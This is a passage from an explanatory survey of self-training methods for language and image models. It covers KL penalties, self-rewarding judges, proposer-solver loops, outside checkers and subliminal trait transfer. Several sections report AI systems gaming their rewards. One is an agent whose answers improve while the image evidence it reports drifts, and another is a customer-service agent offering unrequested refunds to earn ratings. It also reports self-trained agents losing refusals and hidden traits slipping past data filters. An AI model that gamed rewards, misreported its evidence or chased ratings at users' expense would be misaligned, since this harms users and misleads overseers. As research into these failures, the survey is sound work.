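The best evidence for KL penalties comes from *Flow-GRPO*, in which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, with and without a penalty. One rule-based reward was for the right objects in the right places, and another was for legible text. The third reward was PickScore, a learned model of human preference. The table also gives two learned scores on separate prompts, DeQA for image quality and ImageReward for preference.

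| Reward | KL penalty | Task score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Objects | No | 0.63 → 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Objects | Yes | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text | No | 0.59 → 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text | Yes | 0.59 → 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 21.72 → 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

For objects and text, the penalty preserved image quality and barely lowered the task score, although training took longer. With PickScore, image quality was preserved with or without the penalty, but without it different random seeds produced nearly identical images. The quality scores don't measure this similarity because each is computed from a single image, and they may also have the same errors as PickScore.

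Two later experiments had similar results. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) found that a penalty reduced reward hacking and improved most of the scores not used in training. In *Flow-DPPO* (2026), a moderate penalty limited early hacking and slightly improved the final result.

Gao and colleagues found a penalty less useful with language models. In their runs, gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a penalty achieved no more than stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. *Flow-GRPO* reports that its penalty was not equivalent to early stopping.

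The kind of reward may explain the disagreement. Many pictures show four giraffes, and a reward based on the count gives a sharp picture and a distorted one the same score. The penalised optimum keeps the original odds between two such pictures, so it preserves the generator's tendency to draw sharp ones. When the reward model scores worse outputs higher, as in the three-output example, the penalty and the reward conflict. In that example, β = 0.1 improves quality and β = 0.02 ruins it, even though the proxy reward is higher at β = 0.02. Setting the penalty therefore requires a measure of quality other than the proxy reward.

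A penalty can also hold back useful learning. *GARDO* (2025) argues that the starting model is usually far from ideal, so staying close to it slows progress. In *iADD* (2026), a KL penalty made training more resistant to reward hacking, but the paper's own method achieved a better balance of reward and diversity without one.

A divergence penalty doesn't guarantee variety either. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* points out that training estimates the penalty from the current model's samples. Once the model stops producing some kind of image, those samples can't reveal that it is missing. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to compute the divergence over real data instead, so that the model is still penalized for leaving out images it has stopped making.

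## Models that grade themselves and write their own problems

A reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains against it. But when a model grades its own answers, every update changes how it grades as well as how it answers. In some loops the model also writes its own problems, so its mistakes can affect the question, the answer and the score.

### Self-rewarding language models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Llama 2 70B both to answer requests and to grade answers. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A model had written the grades, but the researchers kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as people had. Each round then had four steps:

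1. A separate, fixed language model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer from 0 to 5, three times, and the three grades are averaged.
4. The model trains to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns directly from such pairs.

The table shows the model before self-rewarding and after each of two rounds. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

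| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Judge's agreement with human rankings | Average answer length | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 | 60.3% |
| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 | 59.3% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 | 57.7% |

The judge improved during the self-rewarding rounds even though they added no new grading examples. But most of its improvement came earlier, from human-checked grades, which raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. Self-rewarding added only another 3 points.

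Answer length grew by 42% in the first round and 64% in the second, while the win rate rose by about 5 points each time. If the judge is slightly biased towards length, the longer of two equally good answers wins more often, and the next model writes longer answers. GPT-4, which decided the win rates, may have the same bias. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote them, and saw the same improvement. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning mostly fell slightly, so the gains were mainly in how the model answered requests.

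### A judge that changes with the model

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler loop, in which an answer's score is the log-probability that the current model gives it. Under the penalised optimum, with the current model as the reference, each round raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales. After t rounds, the original probabilities have the power

(1 + 1/β)^t if the judge changes with the model

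1 + t/β if the judge stays fixed at the start

With β = 1, three rounds give a power of 8 with the changing judge and 4 with the fixed one. A model that starts with 60% on answer A and 40% on B would then reach 96% on A with the changing judge and 84% with the fixed one. The model's distribution sharpens faster with the changing judge because the confidence gained in one round becomes part of the reward in the next. Yuan and colleagues' model writes out its grades, so its drift need not follow this formula.

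The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that when the judge doesn't improve, it limits the quality of feedback and leads to reward hacking. The survey describes a method called Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also grades its own grades and trains on the results. Meta-Rewarding includes a correction for length because judges tend to favour longer answers.

Models also tend to score their own answers generously. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their own answers out of 10, and 10 was the most common score for every model. A bonus shared by all answers doesn't change which one ranks highest, but it wastes data because Yuan and colleagues' method discards pairs with equal scores. The bias changes what the model learns only when it favours some answers over others, as a preference for longer answers does.

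### The generation-verification gap

Self-grading can help only if the grades separate good answers from bad ones. Song and colleagues measure this with the generation-verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f)

Here f is the model that writes the answers, g is the model that grades them, and J is the average true score. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. If the grades are used only to filter the answers, the gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all answers.

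Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, and as a judge it accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Of the answers it accepts, 64% are right, so the gap between their accuracy and the model's overall accuracy is 24 percentage points. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides each prompt's gap by the model's error rate on that prompt. If the rates above held for every prompt, the relative gap would be 24/60, or 40%.

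The effect of further rounds depends on whether the judge repeats its errors. If its errors were independent in each round, accuracy would rise from 64% to 83% and then 93%. If it always gave the same verdict on the same answer, a second round would change nothing, because the judge would already have accepted every remaining wrong answer.

Song and colleagues' results are closer to the second case. They repeatedly filtered and fine-tuned Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes. It fell that far in one round with a simpler judge that scored answers by the probability of the word "Correct". Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, possibly because the judge rejected rare correct answers.

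The gap also depends on the model and the task. For the smallest models, it was zero or negative with nearly every grading method. On factual questions, where a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't check it either, the gap stayed below 1 percentage point even for a 72-billion-parameter model that answered 41% correctly.

Checking a finished Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, but an easy check helps only if the model can carry it out. On small puzzles, Qwen-2 models of up to 7 billion parameters had gaps near zero. The 72-billion-parameter version was right 8.8% of the time and had a gap of 17 points.

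For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model on mathematics problems, three grading methods used separately gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and requiring an answer to pass all three widened the gap to 3.7 points.

### Self-checking on Countdown

He et al. tested self-grading on Countdown, a task where a model combines given numbers to reach a target. Checking an expression takes only arithmetic, even when finding one is hard. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 problems, using each model's own grades of its answers as the reward.

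Reward accuracy, here the share of correct verdicts, fell around step 200 as the models found answers that the judge wrongly accepted. It then recovered and settled above 0.5, while the true reward kept rising. Both models also ended with higher accuracy than when He and colleagues rewarded them for confidence.

The rise in true reward is stronger evidence than reward accuracy above 0.5, which a judge can reach without providing any training signal. For example, a judge that accepts every answer is 80% accurate when 80% of the answers are right.

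He and colleagues class this reward as external because it relies on a checking procedure. But the model carries out the check, so the result still depends on the model's skill. Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved with only one of two checking prompts, while the version trained to follow instructions improved with both, from above 60% to above 80%. These results come from one arithmetic task, so they can't establish how well the method works when checking requires judgment.

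### R-Zero and the 50% target

A model that has mastered a fixed set of problems learns little more from them. Proposer-solver loops address this by training one model to write problems for another to solve. In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), both models start as copies of the same language model and take turns training.

The solver answers each new question ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer's reward is

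1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the batch. The reward is 1 when half the answers agree and 0 when all of them do. Next, the proposer writes 8,000 questions, and a filter keeps those with three to seven matching answers. The solver trains on these with majority-vote labels, and the next round begins.

The target is 50% because GRPO learns only from differences in reward, and the variance of a 0-or-1 reward, p × (1 − p), peaks at p = 0.5.

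R-Zero measures whether the solver's answers agree, not whether they are correct. It gives the full reward both to a hard question that the solver gets right half the time and to an ambiguous question that splits the solver's answers evenly between two readings. Seeking disagreement also makes the labels less accurate, because they come from a vote among the solver's answers, which is less reliable when the solver is unsure. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that label accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

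Huang and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Base's scores on mathematics tests rose by 6.5 percentage points after three rounds, then declined. Smaller models declined sooner, and one with 0.6 billion parameters peaked in the first round.

Label accuracy can rise even as problems get harder. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) starts with a small set of correctly labelled problems and gradually adds harder unlabelled ones. Its pseudo-labels became more accurate over three rounds. Unlike R-Zero, it uses existing problems, so the model can't drift towards writing unanswerable ones.

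Rewriting existing questions is another compromise. In *TTVS*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase unlabelled test questions without changing the answers, then trained them on majority votes within and across phrasings. Qwen3-4B averaged 61.5% on four tests, compared with 54.0% for voting on the original questions alone. Comparing answers across phrasings can expose an answer that depends on wording, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

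### What goes wrong over ten rounds

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero for ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.2% to 49.1% in round three, then fell to 34.6% by round ten.

Many of the questions had become impossible to answer because they had missing conditions or contradictory assumptions. A stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judged 76.5% of the questions valid in round one and 39.5% in round five. Of the round-five questions that passed R-Zero's filter, only 27.6% were valid. Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to remove badly posed questions because these often produce very low agreement among the solver's answers. The filter removes some of them, but it also removes clear questions that the solver answers consistently.

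To test whether invalid questions cause harm, Li and colleagues trained the starting model on 1,273 self-made questions, 507 of them invalid, then repeated the training after GPT-5.6-Sol repaired those 507. The model scored 46.5% with the invalid questions and 49.9% with the repaired ones. The invalid questions removed most of the gain, but they didn't push the model below its starting score in a single training run. The fall to 34.6% probably took several rounds, in which a worse solver also produced worse labels.

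The questions also became repetitive. In round five, three types of problem made up 59.5% of a sample. The repetition penalty did not capture much of this because it groups questions by wording and equals a cluster's share of the batch. A type that filled 30% of a batch would receive a penalty of 0.30 if all its questions fell into one cluster. But Li and colleagues found the most common type spread over 22 clusters, and an even split would reduce the penalty to about 0.014.

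R-Quest, the proposed remedy, checks questions for both validity and novelty. The solver first trains on examples labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol, learning to solve valid questions and reject invalid ones. During the loop, the proposer loses reward if most of the solver's responses reject its question. A frozen copy of the starting model also compares each question with eight others and cancels the reward if any is the same type of problem. If a share q of the batch is the same type as a given question, that question passes the novelty check with probability about (1 − q)^8, which is 43% at q = 0.1 and 6% at q = 0.3.

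| Measure | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics average, best round | 49.1% (round 3) | 51.9% (round 10) |
| Mathematics average, round 10 | 34.6% | 51.9% |
| Share of questions in the five most common types, round 5 | 69% | 24% |
| Majority-vote accuracy on valid questions, round 10 | 2.1% | 54.7% |

Removing the validity check made performance collapse in the later rounds, while removing the novelty check caused only a mild decline and left performance above the starting score. Comparing each question with 16 others instead of eight made the questions more varied but lowered scores, perhaps because the larger comparison blocked harder versions of familiar problems.

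R-Quest's answer labels still come from majority votes, but it is not a closed loop. The solver learned to recognise invalid questions from GPT-5.6-Sol's examples, some of which are reused in every round. The ten-round result therefore shows what a small amount of outside information can do, at least for this model.

Other methods have shorter track records. *R-Diverse* (2026), which targets hidden repetition, reports gains over five rounds, but in Li and colleagues' comparison its best score was 49.8%, less than one percentage point above R-Zero's. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that once a training loop stops producing information the model can learn from, further training amounts to the model copying itself.

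### Absolute Zero and correct answers from code

*Absolute Zero* (2025) also has a model write and solve its own problems, but the problems are about programs, and a Python executor supplies the answers. For example, if the model proposes a program and an input, running the program gives the correct output, so label accuracy doesn't fall as the problems get harder.

The executor's check doesn't show whether a problem is worth learning from. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) discusses Absolute Zero and R-Zero, and attributes the instability of such loops to proposers that drift towards trivial or unsolvable tasks. Correct labels remove one source of drift, but the model still chooses the problems.

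Correct labels also don't guarantee a larger gain on other tasks. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 49.9% in mathematics with R-Zero and 46.4% with Absolute Zero. However, R-Zero had trained on mathematics and Absolute Zero on code, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the labels. On general reasoning, Absolute Zero scored higher than R-Zero with one of the four models, OctoThinker-3B (16.0% compared with 11.1%).

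### Loops that make visual tasks

Vision-language models can also create their own training problems. *MM-Zero* (2026) uses one model to propose a visual task, another to write code that draws the image, and a third to solve it. With no outside data, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's average accuracy on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds and 56.6% after five, with no sign of levelling off. R-Zero also improved for three rounds before it declined, so accuracy could still fall in later rounds.

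Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *VICO*, instead edit existing images in ways that keep the answers correct. They start with 5,000 labelled examples of three kinds:

- For computer-drawn scenes, a rewriter model changes the list of objects, and a program recomputes the answer.
- For charts, it changes the underlying table. A program reads the new answer from the table where possible, and otherwise the edit must leave the answer unchanged.
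- For photographs, it may edit only areas outside the objects that the question is about.

The rewriter's reward is highest when the solver is right half the time. Because the answers are known, the reward is based on the solver's accuracy, whereas R-Zero's is based on agreement among the solver's answers. A question therefore can't earn the full reward just by splitting the solver between two wrong answers.

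After training on edited scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B's average over nine benchmarks rose from 63.2% to 68.4%. Lu and colleagues expect such gains to level off, because a strong solver gets most original images right and only extreme edits would bring it back to 50%. They calculate the best target as

0.5 + ρ × (accuracy on the original image − 0.5)

where ρ runs from 0 to 1 and grows as the cost of unnatural images rises or the solver has less left to learn. At ρ = 0.5 and an original accuracy of 90%, the target is 70%.

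### Better answers with less use of the image

A model can answer correctly without using the image. *VISIONSI* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that improve by rewriting their own instructions while the model's weights stay fixed. This isn't strictly self-training, but it tests the same kind of reward. One method, GEPA, keeps revised instructions that produce more correct answers, judged against true labels.

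GEPA raised the accuracy of three models by an average of 7.3 points. When Jin and colleagues heavily blurred the images, 3.8 points of the gain remained, so about half of it didn't depend on seeing the images clearly. For Qwen3.5-2B, the gain was 7.2 points on clear images and 7.1 under the strongest blur.

One question was what an articulated bus was made of. The original agent answered "metal" and drew a box around the bus. The revised agent gave the same answer but drew the box around a nearby bicycle. It still answered "metal" when the picture was blurred, because its new instructions included that word as an example answer to questions about materials.

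Jin and colleagues use the term "evidence drift" for cases where an agent's answers improve while the image regions it reports as evidence get less accurate. To counter this, their method also rewards boxes over regions that, when blurred, change the model's confidence in the correct answer. Adding the method to GEPA raised average accuracy by 8.3 points and the overlap between reported and true regions by 10.8. More accurate boxes still don't prove that the model based its answer on those regions, because the boxes are only the model's own report.

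### Refusals and other safety behaviour

A reward for solving problems may weaken behaviour it doesn't measure, such as refusing harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested the safety of several models before and after self-training, including four trained with Absolute Zero and a Llama model trained on planning tasks in model-generated environments. All became less safe on the tests. When the researchers ran Absolute Zero themselves and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

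Absolute Zero's answers come from running code, so wrong labels can't explain the decline in refusals. But ordinary training on code might also weaken refusals, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of self-written problems.

SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising tasks suited to its current ability, changed in similar ways. After self-training, it carried out some harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites it had previously avoided.

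Safety can also decline without any change to the weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B solve software problems for three rounds and save advice for itself. With this advice in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Deleting the advice would remove its influence, which is easier than reversing a change in the weights.

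An agent's saved experience can teach it to pursue good ratings at someone else's expense. In one example, a customer-service agent had records of refunds followed by positive feedback, and began offering refunds nobody had requested. Shao and colleagues tested for this problem with 40 constructed cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. More than 60% of the time, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had earned high ratings but harmed users or the business. Because the researchers wrote the histories for this test, the figure doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs in normal use.

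## Outside checks, filters and stopping rules

Self-training goes wrong when nothing outside the model corrects its errors, so the most direct remedy is to add outside information. A proof checker can evaluate every output, while a small labelled test set can only indicate when to stop training. Mixing in real data and penalising KL divergence also limit drift, but without evaluating individual outputs.

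### Training on outputs that pass a check

In 2022, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced STaR, in which a language model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers. STaR keeps the reasoning that ends in the right answer, fine-tunes the original model on it, and repeats. ReST-EM, from 2023, ran a similar loop with larger models, checking mathematics against known answers and code against tests. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from proofs accepted by Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. In 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

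Unfiltered self-training copies right and wrong outputs in their existing proportions. A perfect filter removes the wrong ones. A model that learned perfectly from the rest would give each correct output the probability

old probability of that output / old probability of all correct outputs

Bakshi and Chakraborty's proof that model-made data can't produce a true gain doesn't apply here, because something outside the model judges the data it writes.

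Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, measured how much outside checks help. They trained a small transformer to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. When it gave a single answer, that answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it gave 50 candidates, at least one was that close for 60.4% of matrices, but the most probable candidate was that close for only 19.2%. A new transformer trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than the original, while training only on correct answers nearly doubled accuracy.

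Even a perfect filter leaves some drift. If an unusual method appears in 5% of a model's correct solutions to a problem and the filter keeps ten solutions, there is a 60% chance that none uses it. Easy problems also dominate the training data. With 32 attempts each, a problem the model solves 90% of the time yields about 29 correct solutions, while one it solves 2% of the time has a 52% chance of yielding none.

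Most checks also miss some errors. Bad reasoning can lead to a correct final answer, and a program can pass its tests and still fail on other inputs. Lean rules out invalid steps, but it can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem.

Suppose 10% of a model's programs are correct, and the tests pass all of those plus 5% of the faulty ones. About 69% of the accepted programs are then correct. A filter that only checks whether programs compile lets through more faulty programs, which helps explain why it didn't stop the decline of the code models described earlier.

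### How accurate a checker must be

Feng and colleagues also worked out how good an imperfect checker has to be. Their theorem covers problems with two possible labels. Let p be the share of synthetic labels that are wrong, φ the share of right labels that the checker keeps, and ψ the share of wrong labels that it keeps. The critical error rate is

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data, the new model becomes perfectly accurate if p is below p*, and gets everything wrong if p is above it. The condition p < p* is the same as

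(1 − p) × φ > p × ψ

so right labels must outnumber wrong ones among those that the checker keeps. When most labels are wrong and only two labels exist, the data teach the opposite rule.

A checker that keeps 80% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones has a p* of 0.73, so the labeling model can be wrong up to 73% of the time, compared with 50% without a checker.

In the eigenvalue experiment, Feng and colleagues used checkers that kept every right answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. With 10 million training examples, the new transformer overtook the original when the checker let through 54% of wrong answers (a p* of about 0.65). At that point, only about a third of the training answers were right.

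The original model's error rate was about 80%, so the theorem would have required a p* above 0.80. The experimental threshold differed substantially from the error rate, though Feng and colleagues call the two close. One possible reason for the difference is that overtaking the original model is easier than reaching perfect accuracy. Wrong eigenvalues can also differ from one another, so a model trained on them may not learn a single wrong rule, as it does from wrong labels in the two-label case.

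A more capable model isn't necessarily a better checker. When Feng and colleagues trained Llama-2 on its own news summaries, using Llama-3 to select the summaries worked about as well as selecting them at random, even though Llama-3 writes better summaries. Selecting them by Llama-2's own perplexity worked better and produced a model that beat the original. Feng and colleagues attribute this gain partly to new information, because the summaries covered many articles that the original model had not trained on.

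Estimating φ and ψ requires trusted labels for only a small fraction of the outputs. The estimates can go out of date, because ψ can rise as the model learns to make the mistakes that get through.

### Votes backed by code

Majority voting can use an imperfect checker without relying on it completely. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a second language model turns each solution into a short Python program and runs it. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that solution typically gets five votes instead of one. For example, suppose 20 solutions give the same wrong answer and fail the check, while six give the right answer and five of those pass. The right answer wins by 26 votes to 20.

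On AIME 2024, this method, called T3RL, raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 20.8%, compared with 15.8% for ordinary majority-vote training. The difference is about one and a half problems out of 30, but T3RL also scored higher in the other 14 comparisons of model and test. When the second model judged without running code, the score was 18.3%.

The checker judged only 73% of solutions correctly. On a test as hard as AIME, it would be more accurate if it rejected every solution. Giving verified solutions extra weight was more reliable than counting only those solutions, because a strict filter also discards right answers. With a very weak checker of 0.5 billion parameters, the labels could become less stable than those from plain votes.

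Checking every solution increased the number of tokens by 61% at 64 samples per problem. But T3RL needed fewer samples. With 16 per problem, it reached 20.0% and used 60% fewer tokens than majority voting with 64.

The gain was much larger on logic puzzles, where an automatic solver tested the model's answers against the rules. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5% with T3RL and fell to 48.6% with plain voting. In these experiments, models trained on the test problems themselves, so the results don't show whether verified votes would prevent collapse over a long run on new problems.

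### Buying answers for selected problems

Developers can also pay for true answers to some problems and use votes for the rest. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, using true answers for 20% of the problems in DAPO. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics tests.

| Source of labels | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
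| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| True answers for 20% chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers for all | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Obtaining answers for randomly chosen problems brought almost no benefit, and training still collapsed. Training only on those problems, without any votes, worked better. Removing only the wrong votes also kept training stable, which is strong evidence that they caused the collapse in these runs.

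CARE aims to select the problems where knowing the true answer would change the update most. It measures the distance between the advantages computed from the vote and those computed from the true answer. Suppose four of eight solutions share a wrong answer, two are right, and the other two give different wrong answers. The distance is 5.0, and the two sets of advantages have a cosine of −0.58, so training on the vote pushes the model largely the wrong way. If none of the eight is right, the distance falls to 2.8, because the true answer gives every solution an advantage of zero. If all eight agree on a wrong answer, the distance is zero and obtaining the true answer changes nothing.

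This distance is unknown until the answer is bought, so CARE trains two small classifiers on the answers it has already bought. One predicts which votes are reliable, and the other predicts the distance for the rest. CARE keeps the votes predicted to be most reliable at reduced weight, buys answers where the predicted distance is largest, and drops the remaining problems.

With 20% of the answers, CARE closed 55% to 88% of the gap between votes and full labels. For the smallest model, 40% was enough to match full labels. The method can't teach a model to solve problems it never gets right, and it still needs about 3,500 true answers per pass through DAPO.

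### Stopping early

Researchers can use a few labelled problems to decide when to stop training, even if there are too few to train on. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and tracked accuracy on them during majority-vote training. Accuracy peaked at almost the same step on every test set, so stopping at the peak on the held-out problems kept nearly all of the gain on the other test sets.

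Early stopping requires little beyond saving checkpoints and testing them regularly, but it can't raise peak accuracy. A slow decline could also go unnoticed for a while, because with 170 problems and an accuracy near 40%, the standard error is about four percentage points.

Shafayat and colleagues found that training on the easiest third of DAPO also delayed the decline. They selected these problems without labels, by ranking problems by how often the solutions to each one agreed. The model reached about the same accuracy as one trained with true answers on all of DAPO.

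### Rephrased questions and a slow teacher

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tried to make false agreement less likely without using known correct answers. One version rewords every question and uses the vote on each wording as the label for the other.

Zhang and colleagues' rephrasing, like that in TTVS, catches answers that depend on a question's exact wording. But a model that answers 1 to every question still gets the full reward. Training was stable on MATH and collapsed on DAPO, so rephrasing appears to delay this failure rather than prevent it. It also depends on outside help, since a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrote the questions.

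The second version takes its votes from a slowly changing copy of the model, the teacher. After each step,

new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × current model

where α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. A sudden change in the model therefore barely affects the next labels. This version stayed stable on both datasets. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on DAPO.

| Source of labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC |
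|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 64.1% | 40.8% |
| Rephrased questions | 73.8% | 75.9% | 43.8% |
| Slow teacher | 77.8% | 91.9% | 48.5% |
| True answers | 83.6% | 85.1% | 52.9% |

The teacher does need to change, because keeping it fixed lowered most scores in tests with Qwen3-8B-Base and a Llama model. But it updates so slowly that these runs can't rule out a later collapse. After 300 steps, about the length of the runs on DAPO, the starting model still accounts for roughly a fifth of the teacher's parameters. In a longer run at a constant α, the teacher would eventually absorb whatever errors the model kept making. Drawing votes from the teacher also requires generating a second set of solutions to every problem.

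### Steering away from synthetic images

SIMS, the method in *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, uses a model's own images as examples of what to avoid. It trains a diffusion model on real images, then fine-tunes a copy on images from that model. Each model computes a score, the direction in which to change a noisy image to make it more probable. SIMS combines the two:

final score = (1 + ω) × original model's score − ω × copy's score

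where ω sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the original makes images 0.1 units too bright and the copy, having learned from them, makes them 0.2 units too bright. In a simple Gaussian case, ω = 1 gives 2 × 0.1 − 0.2 = 0, which removes the error. The correction works when the copy repeats and enlarges the original's mistakes. If the copy makes new ones, subtracting its score adds error.

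On ImageNet photographs, the original model had an FID of 2.56. Fine-tuning it directly on 1.5 million of its own images worsened this to 6.07, while SIMS used the same images to improve it to 1.73. SIMS takes twice as much computation to generate an image, because it runs both models. Choosing ω and the length of fine-tuning also requires comparisons with real images.

The evidence that SIMS prevents degradation over many generations comes from a two-dimensional Gaussian. Every generation trained on the same 1,000 real points plus synthetic points from the previous model. The table gives the final error relative to the first model's, using the best ω for each row.

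| Synthetic points | Ordinary training | SIMS |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1.71 | 1.00 |
| 250 | 2.46 | 1.01 |
| 500 | 3.99 | 1.08 |
| 1,000 | 6.69 | 1.20 |

SIMS prevented degradation when there were few synthetic points and limited it when there were many. The experiments with photographs covered only one further generation. In those experiments, SIMS still outperformed the first model when the number of added synthetic images was up to about 60% of the number of real ones for CIFAR-10, but only up to about 20% for a dataset of faces. Developers who collect images from the web may not know whether their data falls below such a threshold.

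### Traits that pass through filters

Some developers filter synthetic data by content, for example by removing text that expresses an unwanted preference. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that this can fail even when the remaining data seem unrelated to the preference.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the basic procedure. A teacher model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers. A filter removes any reference to owls, and a student that starts from the same base model trains on the rest. Cloud and colleagues found that the student still picks up the preference for owls. Their filter discarded 23% to 38% of the number sequences, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026).

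A shared starting point helps explain the effect. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small amount d, and let J be the matrix that turns small parameter changes into changes in output on some text. The two models' outputs then differ by Jd. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJd. The overlap between this step and d is

d · (ηJᵀJd) = η × |Jd|² ≥ 0

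To first order, training on the teacher's text can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. If d includes a preference for owls, training on numbers the teacher generated can transfer some of that preference.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the starting point matters. They counted a run as showing transfer if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table shows results for number sequences.

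| Teacher and student | Runs with transfer | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary for transfer, but makes it much stronger. Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. Training on the random numbers preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. A filter that reads each sequence separately can't detect a signal carried by number frequencies across the whole dataset.

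The cause is disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of training small additions to a network. Tang and colleagues observed it in Pythia-160M when they trained all the parameters, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. The student also may not copy the trait exactly. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students of teachers with a favourite colour often became more likely to name related colours too.

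Traits transfer most strongly between models that share a base model, as is usually the case in self-training, where each generation starts from its predecessor or from the same base model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* reports that traits decay slowly over successive generations. Researchers can detect such a trait by comparing the student with a control student trained on a neutral model's output, but only if they know which trait to test for.
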